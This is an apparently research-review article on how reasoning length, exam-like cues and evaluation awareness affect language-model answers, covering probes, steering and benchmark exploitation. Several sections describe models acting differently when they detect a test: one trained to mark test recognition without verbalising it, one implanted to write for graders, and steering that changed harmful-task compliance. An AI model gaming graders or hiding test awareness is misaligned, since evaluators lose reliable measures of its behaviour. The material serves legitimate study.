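| Easy problem | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard problem | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 28 of 80 right (35%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 right (76%) | 47 of 100 right (47%) |

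Long reasoning raises accuracy by 5 points on the easy problem and 15 on the hard one. In the combined row, long attempts are 29 points less accurate than short ones because 80 of the 100 long attempts were on the hard problem. The correlation between long reasoning and a correct answer is about −0.30, close to the published figures. Yet the model's accuracy would be 65% if it always reasoned at length and 55% if it never did.

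Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. Longer attempts still tend to be less accurate, which is better evidence that something other than difficulty is involved. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer thinking on average, but that shorter attempts at the same question were more often right. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same tendency, and found that the share of failed steps was more consistently related to accuracy than length was.

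That second result suggests why even comparing attempts at the same question can mislead. Suppose a model works out 347 × 6 as 2,072, finds that its total fails a check, and starts again. The slip makes the attempt longer, and the final answer may well still be wrong. Stopping the model before the check would make the attempt shorter but no more accurate, and would remove the model's chance to correct the slip.

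*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on keeping track of what different people believe. Errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to slow thinking, but the same pattern would appear if models wrote longer responses and made more errors when they were stuck on hard questions.

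*To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a different study with a similar title, compared the length of each attempt with the average and spread of lengths among correct attempts at the same question. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below that average length and fell as attempts got shorter or longer. Length made little difference on easy questions or on the hardest ones, which the model rarely solved at any length.

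The method may produce some of that peak, because it scales length by the average and spread of the correct attempts at each question. If only two attempts are correct, neither can fall far from the centre of that scale, but a wrong attempt can fall anywhere on it. This affects the flat result on easy questions less, because nearly every attempt at them is correct.

### Experiments that set the length

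To measure the effect of longer reasoning, an experimenter has to control its length, and requesting a length in the prompt is not enough. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 tokens when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024. Accuracy was the same across the requested lengths, but the actual lengths differed by a factor of only 1.7, rather than four, which weakens the evidence that length doesn't affect accuracy. To control length, the paper recommends setting a hard limit or forcing the model to stop and answer.

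Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, randomised how much written reasoning models were asked to produce. Seven models answered 45 items under five conditions: no written reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, and no limit. Five repetitions of each combination gave 7,875 responses. Bogdan preregistered the prediction that longer reasoning would do harm on questions without a settled answer, such as which of two similar patients should get the only ventilator.

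On the dilemmas, accuracy fell by an estimated 17.3 points with longer reasoning (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Matched items with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models, less certain in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Accuracy is also a looser measure for dilemmas than for multiplication, because marking an answer to a dilemma requires a view of what a good answer is.

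The study's most useful evidence on confounding comes from a second analysis, in which Bogdan used the number of steps the models actually wrote instead of the number assigned. The relation between length and accuracy reversed, even though the responses were the same. Only the analysis by assigned length is protected from confounding, because those lengths were randomised. Models don't follow length requests exactly, so that analysis measures the effect of requesting more steps, which is the right effect to measure for a question about prompt wording.

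*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared unrestricted answers with answers under a strict word limit (50 words for mathematics, 10 for reading comprehension) and with final answers alone. It used 115 problems chosen because larger models did worse on them than smaller ones, and concluded that requiring brevity reversed this ranking. The result may not hold for ordinary problems.

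Training can also shorten reasoning. Zeng and colleagues trained models to drop text that their method classified as redundant, and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.7%. The smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B wrote 64% less, and its accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points.

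These results show that a model can learn to solve problems with much less text. The training used about 40,000 mathematics problems and may also have made the models better at mathematics, so the deleted text could still have been useful to the original model. The output cap probably also cut off some of the original model's longest attempts.

Token counts don't distinguish useful checks from repeated ones, and one trace from the same paper contains both. Early on, the word "Wait" introduced a check that caught a misreading of the problem. More than 1,200 tokens in, the model wrote "Wait" again and reopened a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

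### A model that lost most of its reasoning text

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports another large reduction in output length, this time as a side effect of training. A model organism is a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. In this paper, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

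| Benchmark | Median tokens, original | Median tokens, trained | Score, original | Score, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 875 | 408 | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| BBH | 2,445 | 525 | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 870 | 358 | 85.9% | 81.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 3,356 | 816 | 90.6% | 85.2% |

On BBH, the model generated 79% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. It kept most of its capability, but the same drop raised its error rate by about half, from 4.8% to 7.1%.

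It is unclear how much of this loss came from the shorter reasoning. The training began with about 164,000 invented documents, then moved to chains of thought from which another model had removed all talk of testing, and these edited versions were generally shorter. Either stage could have damaged the model's knowledge, in which case shorter reasoning lowered accuracy by less than the table suggests. The training may equally have taught the model to reason more efficiently. If so, the original model would score far below 92.9% when cut off at 525 tokens.

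The output caps also differed, at 16,384 tokens for the original model and 4,096 for the trained model. This probably matters little, since 95% of the trained model's BBH responses were under about 1,250 tokens.

The same experiment included a test notice with no request for steps. Adding "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" to the trained model's system prompt reduced the median output from 368 to 357 tokens on MMLU and from 486 to 462 on BBH. Accuracy did not improve, going from 88.4% to 88.1% on MMLU and staying at 92.3% on BBH. With 13,937 MMLU questions, a gain of even one point would have been visible. However, this model's training had suppressed reasoning about being tested, and such reasoning is one way a notice could lengthen a normal model's output.

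### How much could a hundred tokens do?

In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the rubric added only about 90 tokens to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at the Medium setting, and the review notice added about 320. Reasoning models often use thousands of tokens on a competition problem.

*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) provides a precise estimate for a change of roughly this size. It compares two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to be brief, using 1,379 questions and 16 responses to each. One method produced 225 fewer tokens per response, out of about 7,000. Both were about 62.07% accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.54 to +0.54 percentage points. Unlike the small arithmetic experiments, this one can rule out any difference large enough to matter on most benchmarks.

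Cutting 3% from a very long chain of thought differs from adding a lot of text to a short one, though. Whether the rubric's extra text could help depends on what the model had already written. The two partial products and the final sum for 347 × 86 take about 60 characters. Responses under everyday wording averaged 886 characters, or about 220 tokens, which is enough to do that calculation more than ten times, so the extra text on a problem like this was probably checking or repetition. Conversions between number bases take more steps, so extra text may have helped more with those.

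A direct test would be to stop GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens on the same problems and make it answer each time. If accuracy levels off before 200 tokens, the longer reasoning under exam wording was unnecessary on those problems. If accuracy is still rising at 400, Ahmed and colleagues may have missed a real gain because their samples were small.

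## Why would exam cues change a model's style?

A model might write differently under exam-like framing for at least three reasons. It may simply be doing what the prompt asks, as when a request for steps produces steps (obedience). Training may have taught it to write long, careful text after exam-like wording, whether or not it registers that anyone is grading (learned association). Or it may infer that someone will grade the answer and write what it expects the grader to reward (writing for the grader). All three could affect the same reply, but they make different predictions:

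| Situation | Obedience | Learned association | Writing for the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading notice, no request for steps | No change | Exam style, if the notice resembles exam text from training | Whatever the model expects graders to reward |
| Request for steps, no test cue | Same length as the full exam prompt | Shorter than the full exam prompt | Shorter, if the model expects graders to reward length |
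| Exam layout around a task the model takes for real use | No change | Exam style | Ordinary style |
| Model has learned that graders dislike long answers | No change | Exam style | Shorter answers |

For length, the evidence favours obedience. It is much less clear why some models also become more formal.

### How training could create the habit

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which largely explains why a model obeys those in an exam prompt. A model could also begin to associate exam cues with a style of answer when it learns to predict ordinary text. Textbooks, for example, often follow a formal question with a worked solution.

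Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the association. In this training, a model writes several replies, each reply gets a numerical reward, and the kinds of reply with higher rewards become more likely. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for neatly set out working. For 347 × 86, "29842" alone scores 1.0, and a correct reply with partial products scores 1.1. If training compares each reply with the average score of 1.05, it makes the worked reply more likely and the bare one less likely, although both are correct. Over many problems, the model would learn to write more without becoming more accurate.

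This habit can depend on exam wording only if the bonus does too. That could happen if graders reward written-out working on exam questions but prefer a single number when the user needs it for an invoice. Ahmed and colleagues suggest an association of this general kind, but they didn't examine GPT-OSS-20B's training.

Writing for the grader has a parallel in psychology. Demand characteristics are cues that let the participants in an experiment guess its purpose, after which they may, knowingly or not, behave as they think the researchers expect. The equivalent argument for language models has four steps:

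1. A model's training text includes descriptions of benchmarks, rubrics and the way developers train models.
2. During reinforcement learning, cues in a prompt can lead the model to reason about what the grader wants.
3. If the grader rewards something besides the right answer, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout, this reasoning earns extra reward.
4. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including the reasoning about graders.

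Exam cues can change a model's style even if the model doesn't have a goal of obtaining reward. But the marking has to be imperfect, because a model gains nothing by guessing the rubric if the rubric rewards exactly what doing the task well would produce.

There is some evidence that training can make a model reason more often about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of an experimental model during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. The share of runs in which the model verbalised awareness of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This doesn't show that such reasoning changed the length or style of the model's answers.

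Some of the change can also come earlier in training. Heidari and colleagues compared successive versions of two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Even before chat training, the models' activations differed somewhat between benchmark prompts and user prompts. The difference became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and then remained stable. After fine-tuning, the share of responses with any sign of verbalised awareness of being tested rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. The larger model's final reasoning version reached 6.1%. Nearly all these signs were weak or ambiguous.

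Nayan and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, mattered more than size. Within a model family, it raised the AUROC for telling tests from real use by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 0.07, and turning on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode made no reliable difference.

These results fit both learned association and writing for the grader, because fine-tuning could teach a model what exam text looks like, what graders want, or both.

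### A grading notice without a request for steps

The most direct evidence on length comes from *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* by Li, Bai and colleagues (2026). (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built EvalDetectBench.) They put contrasting openings before the same school arithmetic problems and compared how many tokens five models produced, expressed as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means both openings led to equally long responses.

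| Openings compared (first ÷ second) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B | Llama-4-Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Will be scored" ÷ a friend asking casually | about 1 | about 1 | 0.78 | about 1 | 1.55 |
| Safety-critical ÷ practice with no stakes | 0.86 | about 1 | about 1 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Only the final answer ÷ show all reasoning | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

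The grading notice didn't change response length much in three of the models, but it shortened Qwen3-30B's responses by about a fifth and lengthened Llama-4-Scout's by about half. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect either. Asking for only the answer, however, shortened every model's responses, by 69% to 77% in the three larger Qwen models. We would expect these results if the models were following instructions.

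The requests appear to have changed the hidden reasoning as well as the reply. In one printed example, Qwen3-14B replied to the answer-only prompt with just "16" but used 222 tokens, so nearly all of them must have been reasoning. When asked for full working, it used 711 tokens, and the printed reply is much too short to account for the extra 489. An instruction about showing steps could therefore explain much of the extra hidden reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B. But Li and colleagues' prompts also said "Answer immediately" or "Take your time", which could affect the reasoning directly.

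Formality changed more clearly than length. Li and colleagues scored each response for exam-like features, such as mathematical notation, headings and a boxed final answer, and subtracted points for contractions. The grading notice raised this formality score by 0.64 in Qwen3-30B and by 1.10 in Qwen3-235B, but lowered it by about 0.2 in the two smaller Qwen models. With the notice, Qwen3-30B wrote shorter but more formal answers.

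Neither prompt asked for formality, so strict obedience doesn't explain why the replies differed in formality. Both remaining explanations could, but a simpler one is that a friend's casual question invites a casual reply, which might account for the entire difference. A third prompt with neither a friend nor a grader would separate the friend's effect from the grader's.

### How probes and steering work

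Prompts can't easily separate learned association from writing for the grader, because every test notice is both information and a piece of wording. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. One way to build a probe is to average these lists over two sets of prompts and subtract:

direction = average activation on test prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

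The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product of the prompt's activation with this direction, so a higher score means the prompt more closely resembles the test prompts.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If test prompts average (3, 1) and ordinary prompts average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0), or (1, 0) once scaled to length one. A new prompt with activation (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5, and the probe ignores the second number. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model is writing:

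new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With a strength of 1, (2.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4). If the model then writes differently, the direction has some influence on its output. A probe alone can't establish that, because a model's activations may contain information that the model never uses.

The direction also has no label to show what it represents. If every test prompt in the example was multiple choice and every ordinary prompt was a chat message, the first number might represent the multiple-choice format. Steering along the direction could then change the style of the answers without affecting anything related to tests.

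### Do probes detect a test, or a test's layout?

Devbunova's usual probe had this problem. It classified most ordinary user prompts as tests when they had a benchmark layout, and it missed every test prompt written as conversation. The failure was much the same at all the layers she reported. Length wasn't the cause, because she had matched the lengths of the benchmark and chat prompts used for training.

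The probe she trained on all four combinations of format and context did much better, but neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test. So even the better probe had not learned to recognise evaluation material in general.

Models' own judgements about whether a prompt is a test also depend on its layout. Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's 5,733 prompts to open models and asked whether each was a test. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.644 and 0.491, where 0.5 is chance. Both recognised more than 90% of the real benchmark questions in benchmark format, but also labelled nearly all the user requests in that format as tests. The best of the 32 models reached only 0.622.

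This somewhat supports learned association, because a model that treats a multiple-choice layout as a test could also have learned a writing style that goes with it. But the experiments only show that layout affects how models classify prompts. They didn't measure how long or formal the models' answers were.

Nayan and colleagues argue that models have an internal signal, unrelated to format, that distinguishes tests from real use. When they reworded questions from a public dataset about whether a model is under developer oversight, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy in classifying them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every reworded version. They conclude that rewording disrupted the model's answers but not its internal distinction.

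*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the same dataset, the test items are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions about testing, and the rest are real user requests. Noël found that surface features alone can largely separate the two groups, and that directions with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of published probe scores. The probe used by Nayan and colleagues may therefore have relied on surface differences that remained after the rewording.

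Noël's main experiment shows how much a probe depends on the prompts used to build it. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. He then measured how probe performance correlated with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. One evaluation wording gave a correlation of −0.82, −0.02 or +0.94, depending only on the ordinary-use wording paired with it. Two published studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both results fell within the range of the 36 pairs.

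These correlations weren't random fluctuations, although a correlation over four models is usually weak evidence. When Noël split the test items in half, each pair of wordings gave a similar trend on both halves. Directions built from the same pair on different items were almost identical, while directions built from different pairs were only loosely aligned, about 68 degrees apart on average.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in probe scores. Noël also calculated a reliability coefficient, where 1 means perfectly consistent comparisons between models. With one pair of wordings, it was 0.018. Adding test items, however many, would raise it to only about 0.021, but adding wordings could raise it to about 0.54. This makes the comparison of Olmo versions less secure, because Heidari and colleagues built each probe from one set of 16 prompt pairs, all contrasting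 a real user with an AI evaluator.

Noël criticises a measurement method and doesn't claim that models lack an internal representation of being tested. Research on truthfulness and refusal often uses the same method, so the problem isn't specific to evaluation awareness.

### Does the cue change as models grow?

Larger models may depend less on formatting to recognise an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or real use and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. In Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, these made up about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a benchmark or working out the purpose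 of the prompt.

The title overstates the result a little, since format was still the main reason in the largest models tested, and those were small by current standards. The explanations may also not reflect how the models reached their answers, as the authors acknowledge.

They partly address this by estimating how much each token contributed to the classification. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. A few formatting marks could therefore largely determine the smaller model's classification, while the larger model's depended on more of the prompt. This comparison covers only two models.

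Singh and Chaudhary also tried to change the models' answers from "evaluation" to "deployment" on 200 prompts. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording changed 48.2% of the answers on average, steering changed 27.0%, and both together changed 70.6%. Steering worked best in the two largest models, which is what we would expect if those models base more of their decision on something other than the wording.

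If the trend continues, learned association should matter most in small models, and writing for the grader should become more plausible as models grow. GPT-OSS-20B is a little larger than the models in this study, so it might rely on either kind of cue.

### What happened when researchers steered the models

Li and colleagues built separate probes for six states, including evaluation awareness, computational effort and the model's assessment of its own ability. They steered each state while the models solved arithmetic problems. The main results for the 14- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models come from 16 problems each. The table gives the results for steering away from the state, no steering, and steering towards it.

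| State | Model | Average words (away / none / towards) | Correct out of 16 (away / none / towards) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering with little effort | 30B | 680 / 686 / 491 | 13 / 13 / 14 |
| High self-assessed ability | 14B | 158 / 147 / 148 | 4 / 6 / 7 |
| High self-assessed ability | 30B | 508 / 503 / 503 | 14 / 14 / 13 |
| Evaluation awareness | 14B | 148 / 147 / 148 | 6 / 6 / 5 |
| Evaluation awareness | 30B | 544 / 503 / 494 | 13 / 14 / 13 |

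The paper highlights two results. Steering effort in the larger model cut length by 28% and improved accuracy by one correct answer. In the smaller model, accuracy was 25% when steering away from self-assessed ability and 44% when steering towards it, a difference of three answers. Compared with the unsteered model, the gain was again one answer, and the larger model showed no gain from this steering.

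The smaller model's low scores are also suspicious. Without steering, it solved only six of 16 school arithmetic problems, far below GPT-OSS-20B's score on the same benchmark. The researchers say a 256-token limit made an earlier run of the larger model unreliable, and they repeated it with a limit of 4,096. They don't report the limit for the smaller model, but its responses averaged about 150 words, some with mathematical notation, which is consistent with a 256-token limit. Steering may therefore have changed how often the model reached an answer before the cut-off, rather than how well it reasoned.

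The cut in length is also less certain than it looks. Without steering, the larger model averaged 686 words in the effort test but 503 in the other two, a difference nearly as large as the effect of steering. The tests may have used different problems, but the difference shows how much the averages can vary with only 16 responses.

Steering towards evaluation awareness left the length of the smaller model's responses unchanged. The larger model's responses were about 9% shorter than when the researchers steered it away from awareness. Accuracy changed by at most one answer. The responses also became less formal. In the larger model, the average number of contractions rose from 2.4 to 4.9, and headings became less common.

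This is hard to reconcile with the effect of the grading notice, which made the same 30-billion-parameter model more formal. Li and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the probe's direction and their measure of formality. The direction may also separate the two kinds of prompt without making the model formal. The samples are also small enough that the change could be noise.

The strength of the steering may matter too. Li and colleagues added a direction of length one, which could be a very small change if the activations are large. Heidari and colleagues scaled their direction to the average size of the activations. That raised ratings of how clearly a response showed evaluation awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. They measured talk about testing, so their results don't show whether awareness changes response length.

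Nayan and colleagues found that steering a single layer had almost no effect on three models' ability to tell tests from real use. Steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its AUROC by up to 0.123, while steering with random directions of the same kind had no such effect. This control matters because any large enough disturbance could make a model worse at a task.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models by editing their parameters. They collected passages in which three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters discussed being tested, and trained a probe to distinguish these passages from ones about the task. They then found the 800 rows of parameters most closely aligned with the probe's direction and shifted them along it.

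On held-out harmful requests, this steering raised the share of responses in which QwQ-32B showed evaluation awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.8%. Behaviour also changed, but differently in each model. The table shows how often the models carried out harmful tasks that named real institutions.

| Model | Steered away from awareness | Unsteered | Steered towards awareness |
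| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Steering towards test awareness made two of the models much more likely to carry out the tasks, while steering away from it doubled how often the third carried them out. Since the effect differed between models, it is risky to assume that all models become wordier or more careful when they recognise a test.

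The passages used to build the probe came from discussions of harmful requests, where models often write about whether someone is testing their willingness to comply. The probe's direction may therefore reflect reasoning about refusal as well as about tests, and may not resemble whatever an arithmetic rubric activates. Abdelnabi and Salem didn't report the length of the answers or accuracy on ordinary problems.

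### A style that reveals an unstated belief

A more direct way to test whether a model writes for the grader is to give it a belief about what graders like. Tim Hua and colleagues did this by further training Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B on invented documents that described evaluators as preferring Python code with type hints and ordinary users as preferring simple code. Type hints are notes in a program about what kind of value each item should hold. They rarely affect how the program runs, so they are almost purely a matter of style.

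A researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then gave this model coding problems and told it plainly whether it was being evaluated or in real use. The model added type hints in about 70% of its answers when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was in real use. Before the extra training, it added them in 11% to 12% of answers in both cases.

The documents described what evaluators prefer, so the model seems to have used a general claim about graders to choose its style. This is good evidence that a model can write for its grader. The original model received the same test notices but didn't change its use of type hints, perhaps because nothing in its training had suggested that evaluators like them.

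With reasoning on, nearly all the extra type hints came in responses that mentioned the evaluation. When prompted to answer without reasoning, the model almost never mentioned the evaluation, but it still used type hints in about 25% of answers under the test notice, compared with 11% in real use. This gap suggests that the model responded to the notice without saying that it recognized an evaluation.

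The researcher also regenerated responses that mentioned the evaluation, up to 20 times, until the mention disappeared. About half of the new responses still had type hints. The reasoning may have led to the same style without mentioning a test, for example by referring to "professional coding standards". Searching a chain of thought for words such as "evaluation" can therefore miss part of the effect.

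UK AISI describes the work as a small experiment in a simple setting. Most other wordings of the notices had much weaker effects, although none of them appeared in the training documents. The notices were also more explicit than a rubric or question number, which a model would have to interpret before acting on a belief about graders.

### Which explanation fits the change in length and style?

Instruction-following best explains most of the additional length. In tests by Li and colleagues, instructions about showing reasoning changed response length in all five models, while a grading notice had no consistent effect. The code-repair results from GPT-OSS-20B also fit this explanation. Both framings required the same form of output, and exam wording made the replies shorter, whereas a general tendency to write more in exams should have made them longer.

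Llama-4-Scout is the main exception, since the grading notice lengthened its responses by about half. Its answers were often very short, so a few added sentences could account for the increase. But the prompt didn't ask for those sentences, and either a learned association or an expectation about graders could explain them.

The evidence on formality doesn't favour one explanation. Models are very sensitive to benchmark layout, which makes a learned association plausible, but the layout experiments didn't measure style. The type-hint experiment measured it, but in a model with an implanted belief. The evidence on hedging is even less clear. Steering self-assessed ability reduced hedging in one of the models that Li and colleagues tested and increased it in another, and none of these experiments isolated the effect of a grading notice on hedging.

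None of them tested GPT-OSS-20B either, but the type-hint method could help separate the explanations there. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that examiners prefer short answers and another on documents saying they prefer full working. Both copies would then answer arithmetic problems with and without a plain exam header that doesn't ask for steps. If both wrote more with the header, a learned association would be the better explanation. If the first wrote less and the second wrote more, the models would be fitting their answers to the grader's preferences.

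## When does recognising a test change the score?

Exam-like wording alone doesn't give a model a way to score higher. For example, telling a model that its answer will be graded doesn't help it multiply 347 by 86. Other features of a test can raise the score. The right answer may appear among four options, the problem may come from the model's training data, or the marking files may be stored where the model can read them. A test can also give a model a reason to score lower.

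A higher score does not reflect greater ability if the gain disappears when researchers hide the answer options or alter the problem. A gain also doesn't show that the model recognised a test, because answer options are just as useful to a model that treats the question as an ordinary request.

### Solving a problem with the answers in view

Take a multiple-choice question:

> An invoice for 86 identical chairs comes to 29,842. What does one chair cost?
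> A. 344  B. 347  C. 354  D. 447

The model has to divide 29,842 by 86 unless it is given the options, which let it use elimination. The price times 86 must end in 2, but 344 and 354 give products ending in 4. Even at 400 each, the chairs would cost 34,400, so 447 is too high and only 347 is left. The model can also work backwards, multiplying each option by 86 until one gives the total: 344 × 86 = 29,584, then 347 × 86 = 29,842. Either method finds the right letter without division, but a customer with a real invoice has no list of prices to choose from.

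*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much models gain from such methods. The researchers tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied what each model saw and when. They removed MMLU questions that make no sense without answer options, such as "Which of the following is true?"

| What the model saw | What the score reflects |
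| --- | --- |
| Question only, with a free answer | Solving the problem unaided |
| Question and options, then reasoning | Solving it with the options in view |
| Question, reasoning, then options | Matching a finished answer to an option |
| Options only | What the options give away |
| "None of the above" sometimes replacing the right answer | Reliance on the right answer being there |

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the researchers report a larger gap for reasoning models. The gap can't be larger for OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.34% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

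Part of the gap is ordinary guessing. With four options, a model that guesses whenever it can't solve a problem should score:

expected score = free-answer score × 0.75 + 0.25

For o3, this formula predicts 83%, so any cleverer method could add at most 17 points. Nearly every model still scored higher with answer options than the formula predicts, although the gap may include some correct free answers that the marking program failed to recognise.

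Another simple explanation is that a model works out a wrong answer and picks the closest option. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only when given options. It was much more common in some smaller models without special reasoning training, reaching 86% in Gemma 3 12B.

When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-response answers. The large gains came when models could reason about the options.

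### What the options give away

Models could often beat chance without seeing the question. With only the answer options, every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above random guessing. On PIQA, a two-option benchmark about everyday physical tasks, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

To find out whether models also gained from combining the question with the options, the researchers calculated a remainder:

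remainder = (question and options − options alone) − (reasoning first − chance)

"Reasoning first" counts a question as correct if the model got it right either as a free answer or by matching its finished reasoning to an option. Suppose a model scores 90% when it sees the question and options together, 35% with the options alone and 70% when it reasons first, and chance is 25%. The first score is 55 points above the options-only score, and the reasoning-first score is 45 points above chance, so the remainder is 10 points. The remainder was positive for all but one of the models in this comparison, and larger in the Qwen3 models than in any non-reasoning model.

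The "none of the above" test shows that expectations about exams can also mislead a model. When the question was hidden, this option was correct a quarter of the time, but reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and non-reasoning models 30.1%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models more often treated the item as a trick question, for which "none of the above" seemed a likely answer. Their lead over non-reasoning models fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

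MMLU-Pro has harder wrong options than MMLU, and ten options per question instead of four. Models usually gained less from its options, but after adjustment for the different odds of guessing correctly, reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute the idea that answering correctly without seeing the question is always a flaw. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. When shown only the answer options, GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning improved this options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little.

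One of the researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning by strategy. Some relied on superficial cues. Asked to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, so the engine was right. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the correct answer.

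More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer it on ARC, their guess matched the real question in 83% of correct replies and 9% of wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, though no guess reproduced a question word for word.

The two papers are compatible. Eliminating 344 because 4 × 6 ends in 4 takes knowledge of arithmetic, so it isn't cheating. But it's a different ability from long division, and a model that can only eliminate options will fail when the user doesn't supply any.

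### Remembering the answer

A model may also have seen the test itself. If a benchmark question appeared in its training data with the answer attached, the model can recall that answer when it recognises the question, even if it doesn't infer that anyone is testing it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between having seen a test problem before and being familiar with its type. A model that has seen 10,000 similar school arithmetic problems may solve a new one by following a learned pattern. Both kinds of exposure can raise a score without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure.

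To detect memorised answers, researchers can change a problem so that its answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory will tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should give a new one.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that recognising a test can change the score. The researchers asked nine models to continue riddles word for word and scored how closely each continuation matched the original. Each standard deviation increase in this memorisation score predicted 1.43 times the odds of a correct answer on the original riddles, but 0.76 times the odds on altered riddles, where the remembered answer was wrong. For a model that would otherwise get 70% right, that means about 77% on the originals and 64% on the altered versions. Easier riddles alone would not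 explain this result, because memorisation should then have predicted better scores on both versions.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of error in logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on 25 well-known puzzles but did much worse than people on 149 altered versions. The models often confidently repeated solutions that no longer fitted.

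Programming problems allow another check for memorisation, because older ones have had more time to enter training data. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of original problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. The gap between its scores on original and altered problems shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1, which implies that its score on altered problems fell only from about 44% to 41%. This is consistent with memorisation of the older originals. The remaining 23-point gap may partly reflect the altered versions being harder.

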